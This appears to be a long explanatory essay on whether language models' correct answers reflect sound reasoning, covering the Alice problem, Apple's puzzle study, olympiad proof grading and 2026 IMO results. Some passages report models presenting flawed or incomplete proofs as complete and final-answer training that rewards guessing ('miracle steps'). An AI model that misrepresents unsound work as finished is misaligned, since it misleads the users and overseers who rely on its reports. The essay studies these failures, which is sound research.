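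A more serious problem is that both auditors were language models. If language models tend to misuse a certain kind of irrelevant number, they may also call such numbers ambiguous, and the audit would then remove the questions that reveal the mistake. Some of the rejected statements suggest this may have happened. One gave last month's sale price, and another gave the weight of the same bags last season. Most people would probably ignore both, and a model that used last month's price would be making a mistake. Having people audit the statements and answer the questions would show how much of the drop came from flaws in the test.

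With 117 questions and a score near 95%, the margin of error is about four points each way. It could be somewhat wider, because several of the questions may be versions of the same problem. The retest rules out a drop of 30 points on the audited questions, but not a drop of three or four points.

Neither test marked the reasoning, and both took the last number in a response as the answer. A model that wrote "60 apricots, including the 4 small ones" would have got no credit. This scoring rule can't explain much of the drop, since the audited questions contained extra numbers too.

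### The Alice in Wonderland problem

A team from the research group LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Center in Germany used a simpler problem. Alice has a given number of brothers and sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The team introduced the problem in *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) and published much more extensive results in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026).

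They gave each model four versions, each at least 30 times. The table shows the answers that the correct method and two faulty ones would produce.

| Alice has | Correct answer | Adding both numbers | Repeating the number of sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 | 5 | 1 |

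The June 2023 release of GPT-4 answered the last version correctly nearly every time but the third almost never. Its usual mistake on the third was to answer 4, which leaves Alice out of the count of sisters. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and some never gave a right answer.

Ambiguity is a poor explanation for these results. Nezhurina and colleagues rewrote the problem to be about male and female friends, stating that everyone mentioned was friends with everyone else and with nobody outside the group, and found similar swings. They also kept the original sentence and changed the question, asking how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original did well on these. The last question has the same answer as the original,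 so the models could count Alice among the girls but often did not count her among her brother's sisters.

GPT-4o's scores in GSM-Symbolic varied by only about 7 points when the names and numbers changed, compared with 67 points between versions of the Alice problem. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that GSM-Symbolic gives no clear evidence that strong models break down, though they suspect that GSM8K questions in the training data may have hidden a breakdown.

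The size of the swings partly reflects how the team ran the models. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1. At that setting, the odds between two possible next words are those at the normal setting of 1, raised to the tenth power:

odds at 0.1 = (odds at 1)¹⁰

If a model prefers the right word by 60 to 40, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it picks the right word 98% of the time. If the preference is reversed, that falls to 2%. A modest change in preference can therefore cause a very large change in the score. The team report that the main pattern held under other settings, so the swings are real, but the model's underlying ability may vary less than its scores do.

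### Right answers to the Alice problem

When the stronger models answered correctly, their explanations were mostly correct too. Some of the weaker models' right answers came from several mistakes that happened to produce the right number. Nezhurina and colleagues found such cases by reading the responses and corrected the scores by hand, but they do not report how many they found, so there is no false positive rate to compare with those from mathematics.

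The 2024 paper comes closest to measuring how often right answers come from wrong reasoning with a harder problem about Alice's cousins. The researchers read every response and counted it as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each scored 3.8%, and GPT-4o scored 1.5%. Without the number of right answers rejected for wrong reasoning, the false positive rate is unknown.

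Other experiments detect unsupported answers indirectly. On the version with four sisters and one brother, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two other models did well when told to write only the answer, and much worse when they could explain their reasoning. Models normally do better when they have room to reason. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the answer-only responses were right by accident. One likely explanation is that the models added the two numbers, which gives the right answer in only this one of the table's four versions.

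They also replaced the numbers with letters, so that the right answer was "M + 1". Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 30% with numbers to almost zero, and GPT-4o's fell below 5%. But the algebra may have added difficulty for models that could solve the numerical versions soundly.

The clearest demonstration used models that had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. After seeing a few solved examples, they answered new versions correctly. They were then asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, which is the number of brothers given in the question. The models still added one to the number of sisters, because they had learned a rule that fitted every example without learning why it worked.

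### Did the Alice problem leak?

The team made the problem public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June and solved all four versions almost every time, including when Bob replaced Alice. It did badly on a version that the team had not yet published, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (The answer is seven, because Bob counts too.)

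Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had entered the model's training data. To show that this could produce the same pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. It also learned the version with Bob in place of Alice, but it still failed when both Alice and Bob appeared.

This shows only that a leak is possible. The problem would have had at most about seven weeks to enter Anthropic's training data. The unpublished version also gives one number for Alice and the other for Bob, whereas the original gives both for Alice, so it may just be harder. On a later version of the cousins problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to 40%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20%. The team suspect exposure there too, but a genuine improvement could produce the same scores.

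### Reasoning models and Alice

The team tested reasoning models on the friends problem, the cousins problem and a puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues, leaving out the two versions most likely to have leaked. On average across the three problems, the largest ordinary models scored well below 20%, most of the reasoning models with 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%.

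DeepSeek's models give the cleanest comparison. The company made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and R1 did far better than V3 on the friends problem. Size therefore cannot explain the gain. But high scores in competition mathematics did not guarantee success on this much easier problem:

| Reasoning model | MATH 500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
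| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Accuracy also continued to vary widely between versions of the same puzzle. On the puzzle about colleagues, o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when Alice had one female colleague and less than 10% of the time when she had six. The two versions have the same structure, but the first may be easier because the one female colleague must be Matilda, the person the question is about, which leaves fewer people to distinguish.

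The newest OpenAI model in these tests is o3-mini, from January 2025. The results show a large improvement from ordinary models to early reasoning models, but they can't show whether the accuracy of the leading models of late 2026 still changes when a problem is altered.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, increased the length of the solution, which the Alice problem had kept nearly constant. It used four puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solver swaps two rows of pieces in Checker Jumping, takes pairs of people across a river in a small boat in River Crossing, and rearranges stacks of blocks in Blocks World.

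A simulator checked every move, which is much stricter than scoring only the final answer, because a model can't pass if it makes an illegal move along the way. The paper therefore offers little evidence of right answers from wrong steps. Its argument is about what failure on large puzzles implies about success on small ones.

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, summarises the original paper's results and disputes its conclusion. On small puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium ones, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were clearly ahead. On large ones, every model scored zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but they began to write shorter ones near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they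 were well below their output limit.

Apple's team also gave the models the best method for the Tower of Hanoi, so they didn't have to discover it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. This result is the strongest support for the brittleness critique, because Linzen argued that a system should apply an algorithm reliably.

### Long answers and small errors

The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Khan and colleagues estimate that each move takes about eight tokens (the word fragments that models write) and that the models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. The table compares the length of a full solution with that limit and gives the chance of finishing without an error if each move is right 99.99% or 99.9% of the time.

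| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No error at 99.99% | No error at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 97% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 90% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 66% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 44% | under 0.1% |

In the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks, the list of moves alone exceeds the output limit, so a score of zero at that size is not evidence of how well a model reasons. But the limit can't explain a failure with 10 disks, where the moves take only about 8,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a later test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on the same puzzle in which no output was cut off, so any failures there had another cause.

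A better explanation is that small errors add up, as they do in long multiplication. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the success rate falls from 77% with 8 disks to 2% with 12, so a constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. If so, the model may have used the right method on both the small and the large puzzles, with occasional slips that would still make it unreliable.

This explanation can be tested by comparing two puzzles that take the same number of moves. Checker Jumping with n pieces on each side takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 15 pieces on each side take 255 moves, the same as the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks. If the number of moves were all that mattered, a model should do equally well on both. *LEAD* (2026) uses these two puzzles, supplies the best strategy for each, and distinguishes choosing a wrong move from writing down the wrong position after a move. It also compares asking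 a model for the whole solution with giving it only the current position and asking for one move. A model that succeeds only in the second case can apply the rule but fails to keep track of the position over a long solution. The subtitle of *LEAD* attributes the failure to a "No-Recovery Bottleneck", which is consistent with the mathematics of long multiplication, where accuracy depended on whether a model could return to the right value after a mistake.

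### Impossible crossings and the use of tools

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Khan and colleagues credit this objection to a 2025 reply by Lawsen and a discussion on Twitter. In the classic puzzle, a three-person boat can take five pairs across but not six. A model's failure to solve an impossible puzzle is not evidence about its reasoning, and a model that says the puzzle is impossible should be marked correct.

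But models also failed solvable puzzles. When Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, and did not let it run code, it found no valid solution. In some trials it declared the puzzle "logically impossible". The same faulty search would have led to the right answer if the question had been whether six pairs could cross, because six pairs cannot.

They argue that the real obstacle was the ban on tools, since a person would write a program instead of listing thousands of moves. With code, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the puzzle for up to five pairs. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini's first plan was also faulty, but it simulated the plan and, when the plan failed, switched to one that worked.

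These are a few conversations with two models, so they are weak evidence of how often either succeeds. They do show that a model can catch its own mistake when it has a way to check. They don't measure how reliably a model can carry out a long procedure in its own chain of thought, which was Apple's question.

Bubeck's claim that models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the problem does address that question. He gave Quanta Magazine no figures for it, and said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. In the same essay, Kambhampati thinks that Apple's team had found how many steps the models' training had prepared them to follow, and that newer models have raised this limit unevenly. Both men could be right about the scores, but they differ on whether a model that now solves the 12-disk puzzle has learned the procedure or has seen enough longer examples. Rerunning the test at steadily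 increasing sizes would help to show which explanation is right.

### Three outcomes of a retest

When a newer model passes a test that an older one failed, the model may have improved, the test may have been faulty, or the test may have leaked into the training data. The newer model's results on the old questions alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers also need to run the older model on a corrected test and the newer model on fresh questions of the same kind.

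| Older model, corrected test | Newer model, published questions | Newer model, fresh questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The test was faulty |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The test had leaked |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The model improved |

The GSM-Symbolic test with irrelevant statements belongs in the first row, because GPT-4o passed once the researchers removed the doubtful questions. A human audit could still show that the models were responsible for part of the drop in accuracy.

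On the Alice problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the second row, though it may have partly improved. The early reasoning models are closer to the third row, because they did much better than ordinary models on the versions least likely to have leaked but were still unreliable.

The tests in *The Illusion of Thinking* were faulty where the puzzles had no solution or the answer was too long for the output. The other failures in the paper reflect real limits of early reasoning models. Bubeck's statement would put GPT-5.5 and its successors in the third row, but supporting it would require scores for both these and the older models on solvable puzzles of manageable length.

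Even the third row covers only answers, so a model that always added one to the number of sisters would pass every new version of the Alice problem.

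## Contest mathematics: final answers against full proofs

A model that always adds one to the number of sisters would reveal this shortcut if it had to prove its answer. Some mathematics contests require a proof, while others require only a number.

Each answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, and markers check only that answer. Students who do well can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems and requires a full proof for each. Experts mark each proof out of 7, so a perfect score is 42. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has the same format. In both olympiads, a correct answer with no supporting argument earns few or no points.

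Contests also set new problems every year, so a model tested within hours of their release cannot have seen them in training. This matters because *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent contests, found strong signs that questions from the 2024 AIME had leaked into training data.

The USAMO is harder than the AIME, so a model that scores lower on it may lack ideas as well as rigour. In 2025, two research teams avoided comparing contests of different difficulty by marking the same solutions twice, once for the answer and once for the argument.

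### The 2025 USA olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 reasoning models four attempts at each of the six USAMO problems, starting within hours of the contest. They warned the models in the prompt that human judges would grade the proof and deduct marks for skipping important steps. The four markers had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently, using a scheme the research team had written because the contest does not publish one.

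| Model | Total out of 42 | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Other four problems | Model's name hidden from markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | No |
| o3 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | No |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | No |
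| o1-pro | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | Yes |

The figures are rounded averages, so some rows do not add up exactly. The other three models scored between 1.2 and 1.8. The seven weakest models wrote 168 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks. o4-mini, which had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, earned 19% of the points here.

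Problem 5 shows how far an answer can be from a proof. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(1 / (n + 1)) · (C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ)

is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2, the sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, and it has to be divisible by 3. That fails for every odd k and works for every even k. A solver can therefore guess after one line that the answer is "all even numbers", which is correct. The hard part is to prove that even numbers work for every n. In one attempt, the model QwQ found the right set, then decided that the problem required a single boxed number and gave its final answer as 2. Its average score on the problem was 0.0.

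The original DeepSeek-R1 went wrong on the same problem by miscalculating. It claimed that k = 4 fails at n = 7 because the sum is 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, or 8 × 424,377. The model could have caught the mistake without redoing the calculation, because for n = 7 the terms come in equal pairs, so their sum must be even.

People who fail an olympiad problem usually know they have failed, but the models nearly always presented their solutions as complete. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

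### Right answers on the IMO shortlist

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) used 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 IMO shortlists, from which the organisers choose each year's contest problems. Seven evaluators, who had national olympiad medals or a relevant doctorate, completed or in progress, marked solutions by five models as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Where a problem had a definite final answer, they also recorded whether the model had found it.

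| Model | Right final answers | Right answers with a fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The false positive rate was therefore between 86% and 100%, far above anything the 2022 markers found on easier problems. But these figures probably come from few solutions. The smallest counts that fit them are 48 right answers across all five models, 3 of them with a fully correct solution. The models also may not have attempted the same problems, since DeepSeek-R1's overall results fit a set of 104 problems but not one of 455. The table is therefore good evidence that sound solutions were rare, but not that o3-mini reasoned better than DeepSeek-R1.

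One of the published solutions has a gap that is easy to locate. The problem asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that, for all a and b,

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

The answer is f(n) = 0, together with f(n) = 2n + c for any integer c. The model assumed that f had the form kn + c, substituted this into the equation, and found exactly these functions. About all other functions it wrote only that they lead to "more complex conditions" and that no further solutions appear to exist. But ruling them out is the main difficulty of the problem, and takes four steps:

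1. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = f(0) + 2f(b).
2. Setting b = 0 gives f(f(a)) = f(2a) + 2f(0). Comparing this with step 1 gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0).
3. Using both results in the original equation gives f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0).
4. Setting b = 1 shows that f(a + 1) − f(a) is the same for every a, so f must have the form kn + c.

The model's calculation is a proof only after step 4. The model had assumed the conclusion of the hard part, and its answer was right because that assumption happened to be true.

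In another published solution, a model had to find how many knights someone can always place in a labyrinth of n walls so that no two of them can meet. It worked out 2, 3 and 4 for n = 1, 2 and 3, then extended the pattern to n + 1, which is right. Extending a pattern from small cases in the same way gives the wrong answer for the maximum number of regions made by joining six points on a circle with chords, which is 31 rather than 32.

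### Inequalities with every step checked

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on IneqMath, a set of 200 new olympiad-level problems. About half ask for the best possible constant in an inequality. The rest ask the model to choose the relation between two expressions from six options. A language model checked each final answer, and four others checked the steps for generalising from a few examples, logical gaps, reliance on rounded numbers, and miscalculations. A solution passed only if all five accepted it.

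| Model | Right final answer | Right answer and accepted steps | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Apart from o3, the reasoning models in the table found many more right answers than GPT-4o, but the judges rejected the reasoning behind most of those answers. Lucky choices among the six options can't explain this, because o1's false positive rate was about the same on the questions that asked for a constant (88%) as on those with options (86%). o3 found about as many right answers as GPT-4o, and the judges accepted the reasoning behind more than half of them. However, o3's lower false positive rate may overstate how well it reasons. The test limited models to 10,000 tokens, and o3 did better with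 a higher limit, so the attempts it finished may have been on the easier problems.

GPT-4o's solution to a problem about triangles shows how two slips can hide each other. The sides a, b and c add up to 3, and the model must compare a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 with 13/3. If a = x + y, b = y + z and c = z + x, then x + y + z = 3/2 and the expression becomes

(4/3) · ((3/2)³ − xyz)

Since xyz is at most (1/2)³ = 1/8, the expression is at least 13/3, and the correct relation is ≥. GPT-4o took this route but wrote that (1/2)³ = 1/6. That makes the lower bound 77/18 (about 4.28), which is below 13/3 and so too weak to prove the relation. But GPT-4o made a second arithmetic error, got 79/18 (about 4.39) instead, and concluded that the relation was ≥. It then tried a = b = c = 1 and found that the expression equals exactly 13/3, but did not address the contradiction with its lower bound of 79/18. The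 expert comment that Sheng and colleagues print with the solution mentions only the first error.

o4-mini made a deeper mistake on a problem about five positive numbers that add up to 5. It had to find the largest possible value of abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab. It argued that the expression stays the same when the letters move round in a circle, so the maximum must occur where all five numbers are equal. That gives the right answer, 5. But the expression ab + bc + cd + de + ea has the same symmetry, and also equals 5 when all the numbers are 1. If a = b = 2.35 and the other three are 0.1, it is about 6.01. The argument would therefore give a wrong answer on a closely related problem, whereas GPT-4o's solution needs only its arithmetic corrected.

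IneqMath's false positive rates include both kinds of fault, and they depend on imperfect judges. Three of the four step judges agreed with human labels 91% to 96% of the time, but the judge of calculations agreed only 71% of the time. A solution must satisfy all four, so if each judge independently rejected one sound solution in ten, only 66% of sound solutions would pass. Correcting for that would raise o1's 8.0% to about 12% and still leave a false positive rate of about 80%. In all four step-judge mistakes that Sheng and colleagues publish, however, the judge accepted a flawed solution.

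### The same problems a few months later

The USAMO table contains the closest thing to a controlled retest. DeepSeek released a new version of R1 in May 2025, and Petrov's team gave it the same six problems under the same marking scheme. Its score rose from 2.0 to 12.6. This time the markers knew which model they were reading, and solutions to the problems had been online for about two months. But nearly all of the gain came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest, and a model that had memorised the solutions should have improved on the hard problems too.

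Google's Gemini Deep Think later solved a harder USAMO problem that models had failed in March. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this was not very surprising, since models such as o3-mini had already shown much of what the solution needed and could plausibly solve it with minor improvements. This seems reasonable because small errors add up over a long proof, as they do in long multiplication. A model can therefore do a fair amount of sound reasoning and still score near zero on proofs, and its score can rise suddenly without a new kind of reasoning.

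### Gold medals in 2025

At the July 2025 IMO, Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The IMO's graders marked its proofs, and Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that they found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Google DeepMind's earlier systems had scored 28 in 2024 with the help of specialist formal languages (Google DeepMind, 2025). Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary English, so its result is more relevant to how language models reason in words.

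OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model, which, according to Willison (2025), solved the same five problems. But Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* notes that OpenAI had not entered the contest, so the IMO could not verify its score. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that no formal rules governed the AI entries, and that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem. But companies could keep quiet about a bad result, so the announced scores are skewed towards good ones.

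These systems were also ahead of the models the public could use. The publicly available models that *MathArena* tested on the same IMO problems all scored below 40%, while the two gold-medal systems scored 83%. Different graders marked the two groups, but differences in marking can't easily explain such a large gap. The comparison is between public and experimental systems, not between older and newer ones.

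### Several attempts and self-checking

Google DeepMind reports that Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. It also had additional training on theorem-proving data. Later in 2025, Shao and colleagues described DeepSeekMath-V2. They trained one model to grade proofs and another to write proofs that the grader would accept, and to look for faults in its own work before submitting it. Unlike training on final answers, both methods encourage a model to produce sound arguments.

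Making more attempts helps only if a system can pick out the good ones. In final-answer contests, it can take a majority vote, but two valid proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common, so there are no matching answers to count. The system has to judge the proofs themselves, and in early 2025 models could barely do so. Mahdavi and colleagues asked the five models they tested to judge a mix of correct and flawed solutions. o1 accepted 39% of the flawed solutions and only 31% of the correct ones.

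A model's balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on correct and flawed proofs, and guessing scores 50%. The five models scored between about 46% and 53%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of about 77% to 88% for six newer models on other sets of olympiad proofs. The proofs and prompts differ, so the two results do not measure progress exactly. The ability matters because a system that could not tell good proofs from bad ones would gain little from a second attempt.

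Letting models write more had a limited effect. In IneqMath, raising o1's token limit from 5,000 to 40,000 left its score at 8.0%. One round of self-criticism raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 43% to 48% on a sample of 40 problems, a gain of two problems.

### Full marks in 2026

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores at the July 2026 IMO. Xiaohongshu said that its model worked without human help and that the IMO's organisers received the solutions for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks.

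Publicly available models did about as well. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-software company Cline, describes a test of eight models without internet access, in which the graders did not know which model had written each proof. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42, Claude Fable 5 scored 41 and Kimi K3 scored 35. The investor Deedy Das ran his own test and gave full marks to all four systems he tried, including Kimi K3. The seven-point difference between Kimi K3's two scores, equal to the value of one problem, could come from the prompt, the grading or chance.

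| Contest | System | Score out of 42 | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, original | 2.0 | Petrov and colleagues, names hidden |
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | Petrov and colleagues, names known |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO graders |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Not the IMO |
| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, by the company's account |
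| IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Cline, names hidden |

Only the first two rows compare scores on the same problems with the same graders. For the rest of the rise, the problems and graders changed along with the models. Easier problems probably did not cause that part of the rise, because the score students needed for a gold medal fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026.

A perfect paper satisfies both meanings of "overcome" because the system solved more problems soundly and supported every right answer. But it covers only six problems, and a system with a 61% chance of writing a sound proof for each problem would produce a perfect paper about once in twenty tries. The case is stronger because several systems scored at or near full marks, although they all faced the same six problems.

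### Research problems in late 2026

Research mathematics has no answer key, and experts can take months to check a proof. Earlier in 2026, the First Proof project gave language models ten research-level problems and paid specialists to grade the results. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the specialists counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. By this standard, the best system, which consulted a "council" of models, got six or seven problems right. The total was uncertain because some proofs were borderline.

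On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

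The three papers, 0.4% of the 722, are only those in which someone found an error within a day. Nobody could read so many research papers that quickly, so this figure doesn't measure how many have unsound reasoning. Better evidence comes from *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), which reports that about 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with proof code that a computer can check. People still have to read the arguments in the other 400 or so.

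### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in its own language follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It isn't a language model, so a false argument can't pass by being fluent. Lean would reject 79/18 where the calculation gives 77/18, and it would reject the guess that every solution of the equation for f has the form kn + c until the proof supplied the missing steps. When Lean accepts a complete proof that adds no axioms of its own, there is, for practical purposes, no doubt that the proof's reasoning is sound. The program Arkoudas and Batzoglou used to check proofs in simplified logic gave the same kind of assurance for much easier problems.

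People still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that uses this subtraction can be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic. Lean would detect a wrong sign in a proof step, but not in the statement itself if the altered statement also had a proof. The English text of a paper may also contain an error that is not in the Lean code.

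The proofs Lean accepts do not show how often the model reasons soundly without it. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs and 10 are sound. If Lean rejects the other 90, the false positive rate falls from 90% to zero without any change in the model. This helps someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it is little evidence that the same model's next answer on a medical or legal question will be sound, because no such program can reject the bad arguments there.

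In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician gives an example of why that difference matters. Every model the writer had asked about a specialised theory of infinite-dimensional categories made the same subtle mistake of applying a rule from ordinary categories that no longer holds. The writer found that the models' arguments were usually correct on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of current research. The models of October 2026 are much stronger, but a reader would still find it hard to spot an error of that kind in one of the 400 papers without code.

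Contest and research mathematics still make the strongest case that later models have overcome the problem. Most retests in other areas check only the answers. In mathematics, markers graded proofs on new problems, and scores rose from almost nothing to full marks in about sixteen months. Neither luckier guessing nor a leaked answer key explains that rise. It shows that the best models can produce sound arguments when a task demands a proof and a person or program will check it. But a model that can prove an answer may still guess when asked only for the answer, as some contest questions allow.

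## Training on final answers, and models as graders

Training on final answers rewards a model for guessing when a question asks only for an answer, so accuracy can rise while some of the faulty reasoning remains. Rewarding the reasoning as well could help, but another model has to grade it because people cannot grade the millions of solutions that a model writes in training. Models often miss bad reasoning when it ends in the right answer.

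### Six ways of being right by mistake

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, final-answer training on about 9,000 mathematics problems. The trained model made four attempts at each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways that bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students then read the solutions, revised the list and sorted the cases into six kinds.

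| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused lines, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
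| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

In all, the students found 152 false positives among the model's 403 right answers, a rate of 38%. (The table adds up to 131, so it does not cover all of them.)

Some of these faults are much worse than others. A solver who forgot to rule out x = 0 can often fix the solution by adding one line. Cancelling the sixes can't be fixed, because the same trick wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. Another solution finds a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22, but its final answer is right by coincidence, because the question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions. Neglected preconditions are the largest group, so part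 of the 38% is carelessness about conditions that happened to hold.

### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues were most interested in miracle steps, where a derivation fails but the correct result then appears without a valid reason. In one case, a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and wrote the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. Dziri and colleagues had already found the same pattern in multiplication and called it a restoration error.

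In a longer example, the task was to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, but both pairs failed at n = 1. It then wrote that it would take a different approach and substituted f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining where this pair came from. The pair is the correct answer, but the model checked it only for n = 1 before presenting it as the only solution.

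To test whether the model could reach such answers without the reasoning, the researchers made it write only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable ones. Depending on the problem set, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive. If these percentages come from the cases in the table, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 20 points, so the true difference may be smaller.

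Mang and colleagues think the model memorised many of these answers from its training text, though they call the evidence correlational. They doubt that blind guessing explains the result, since 64 random guesses among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

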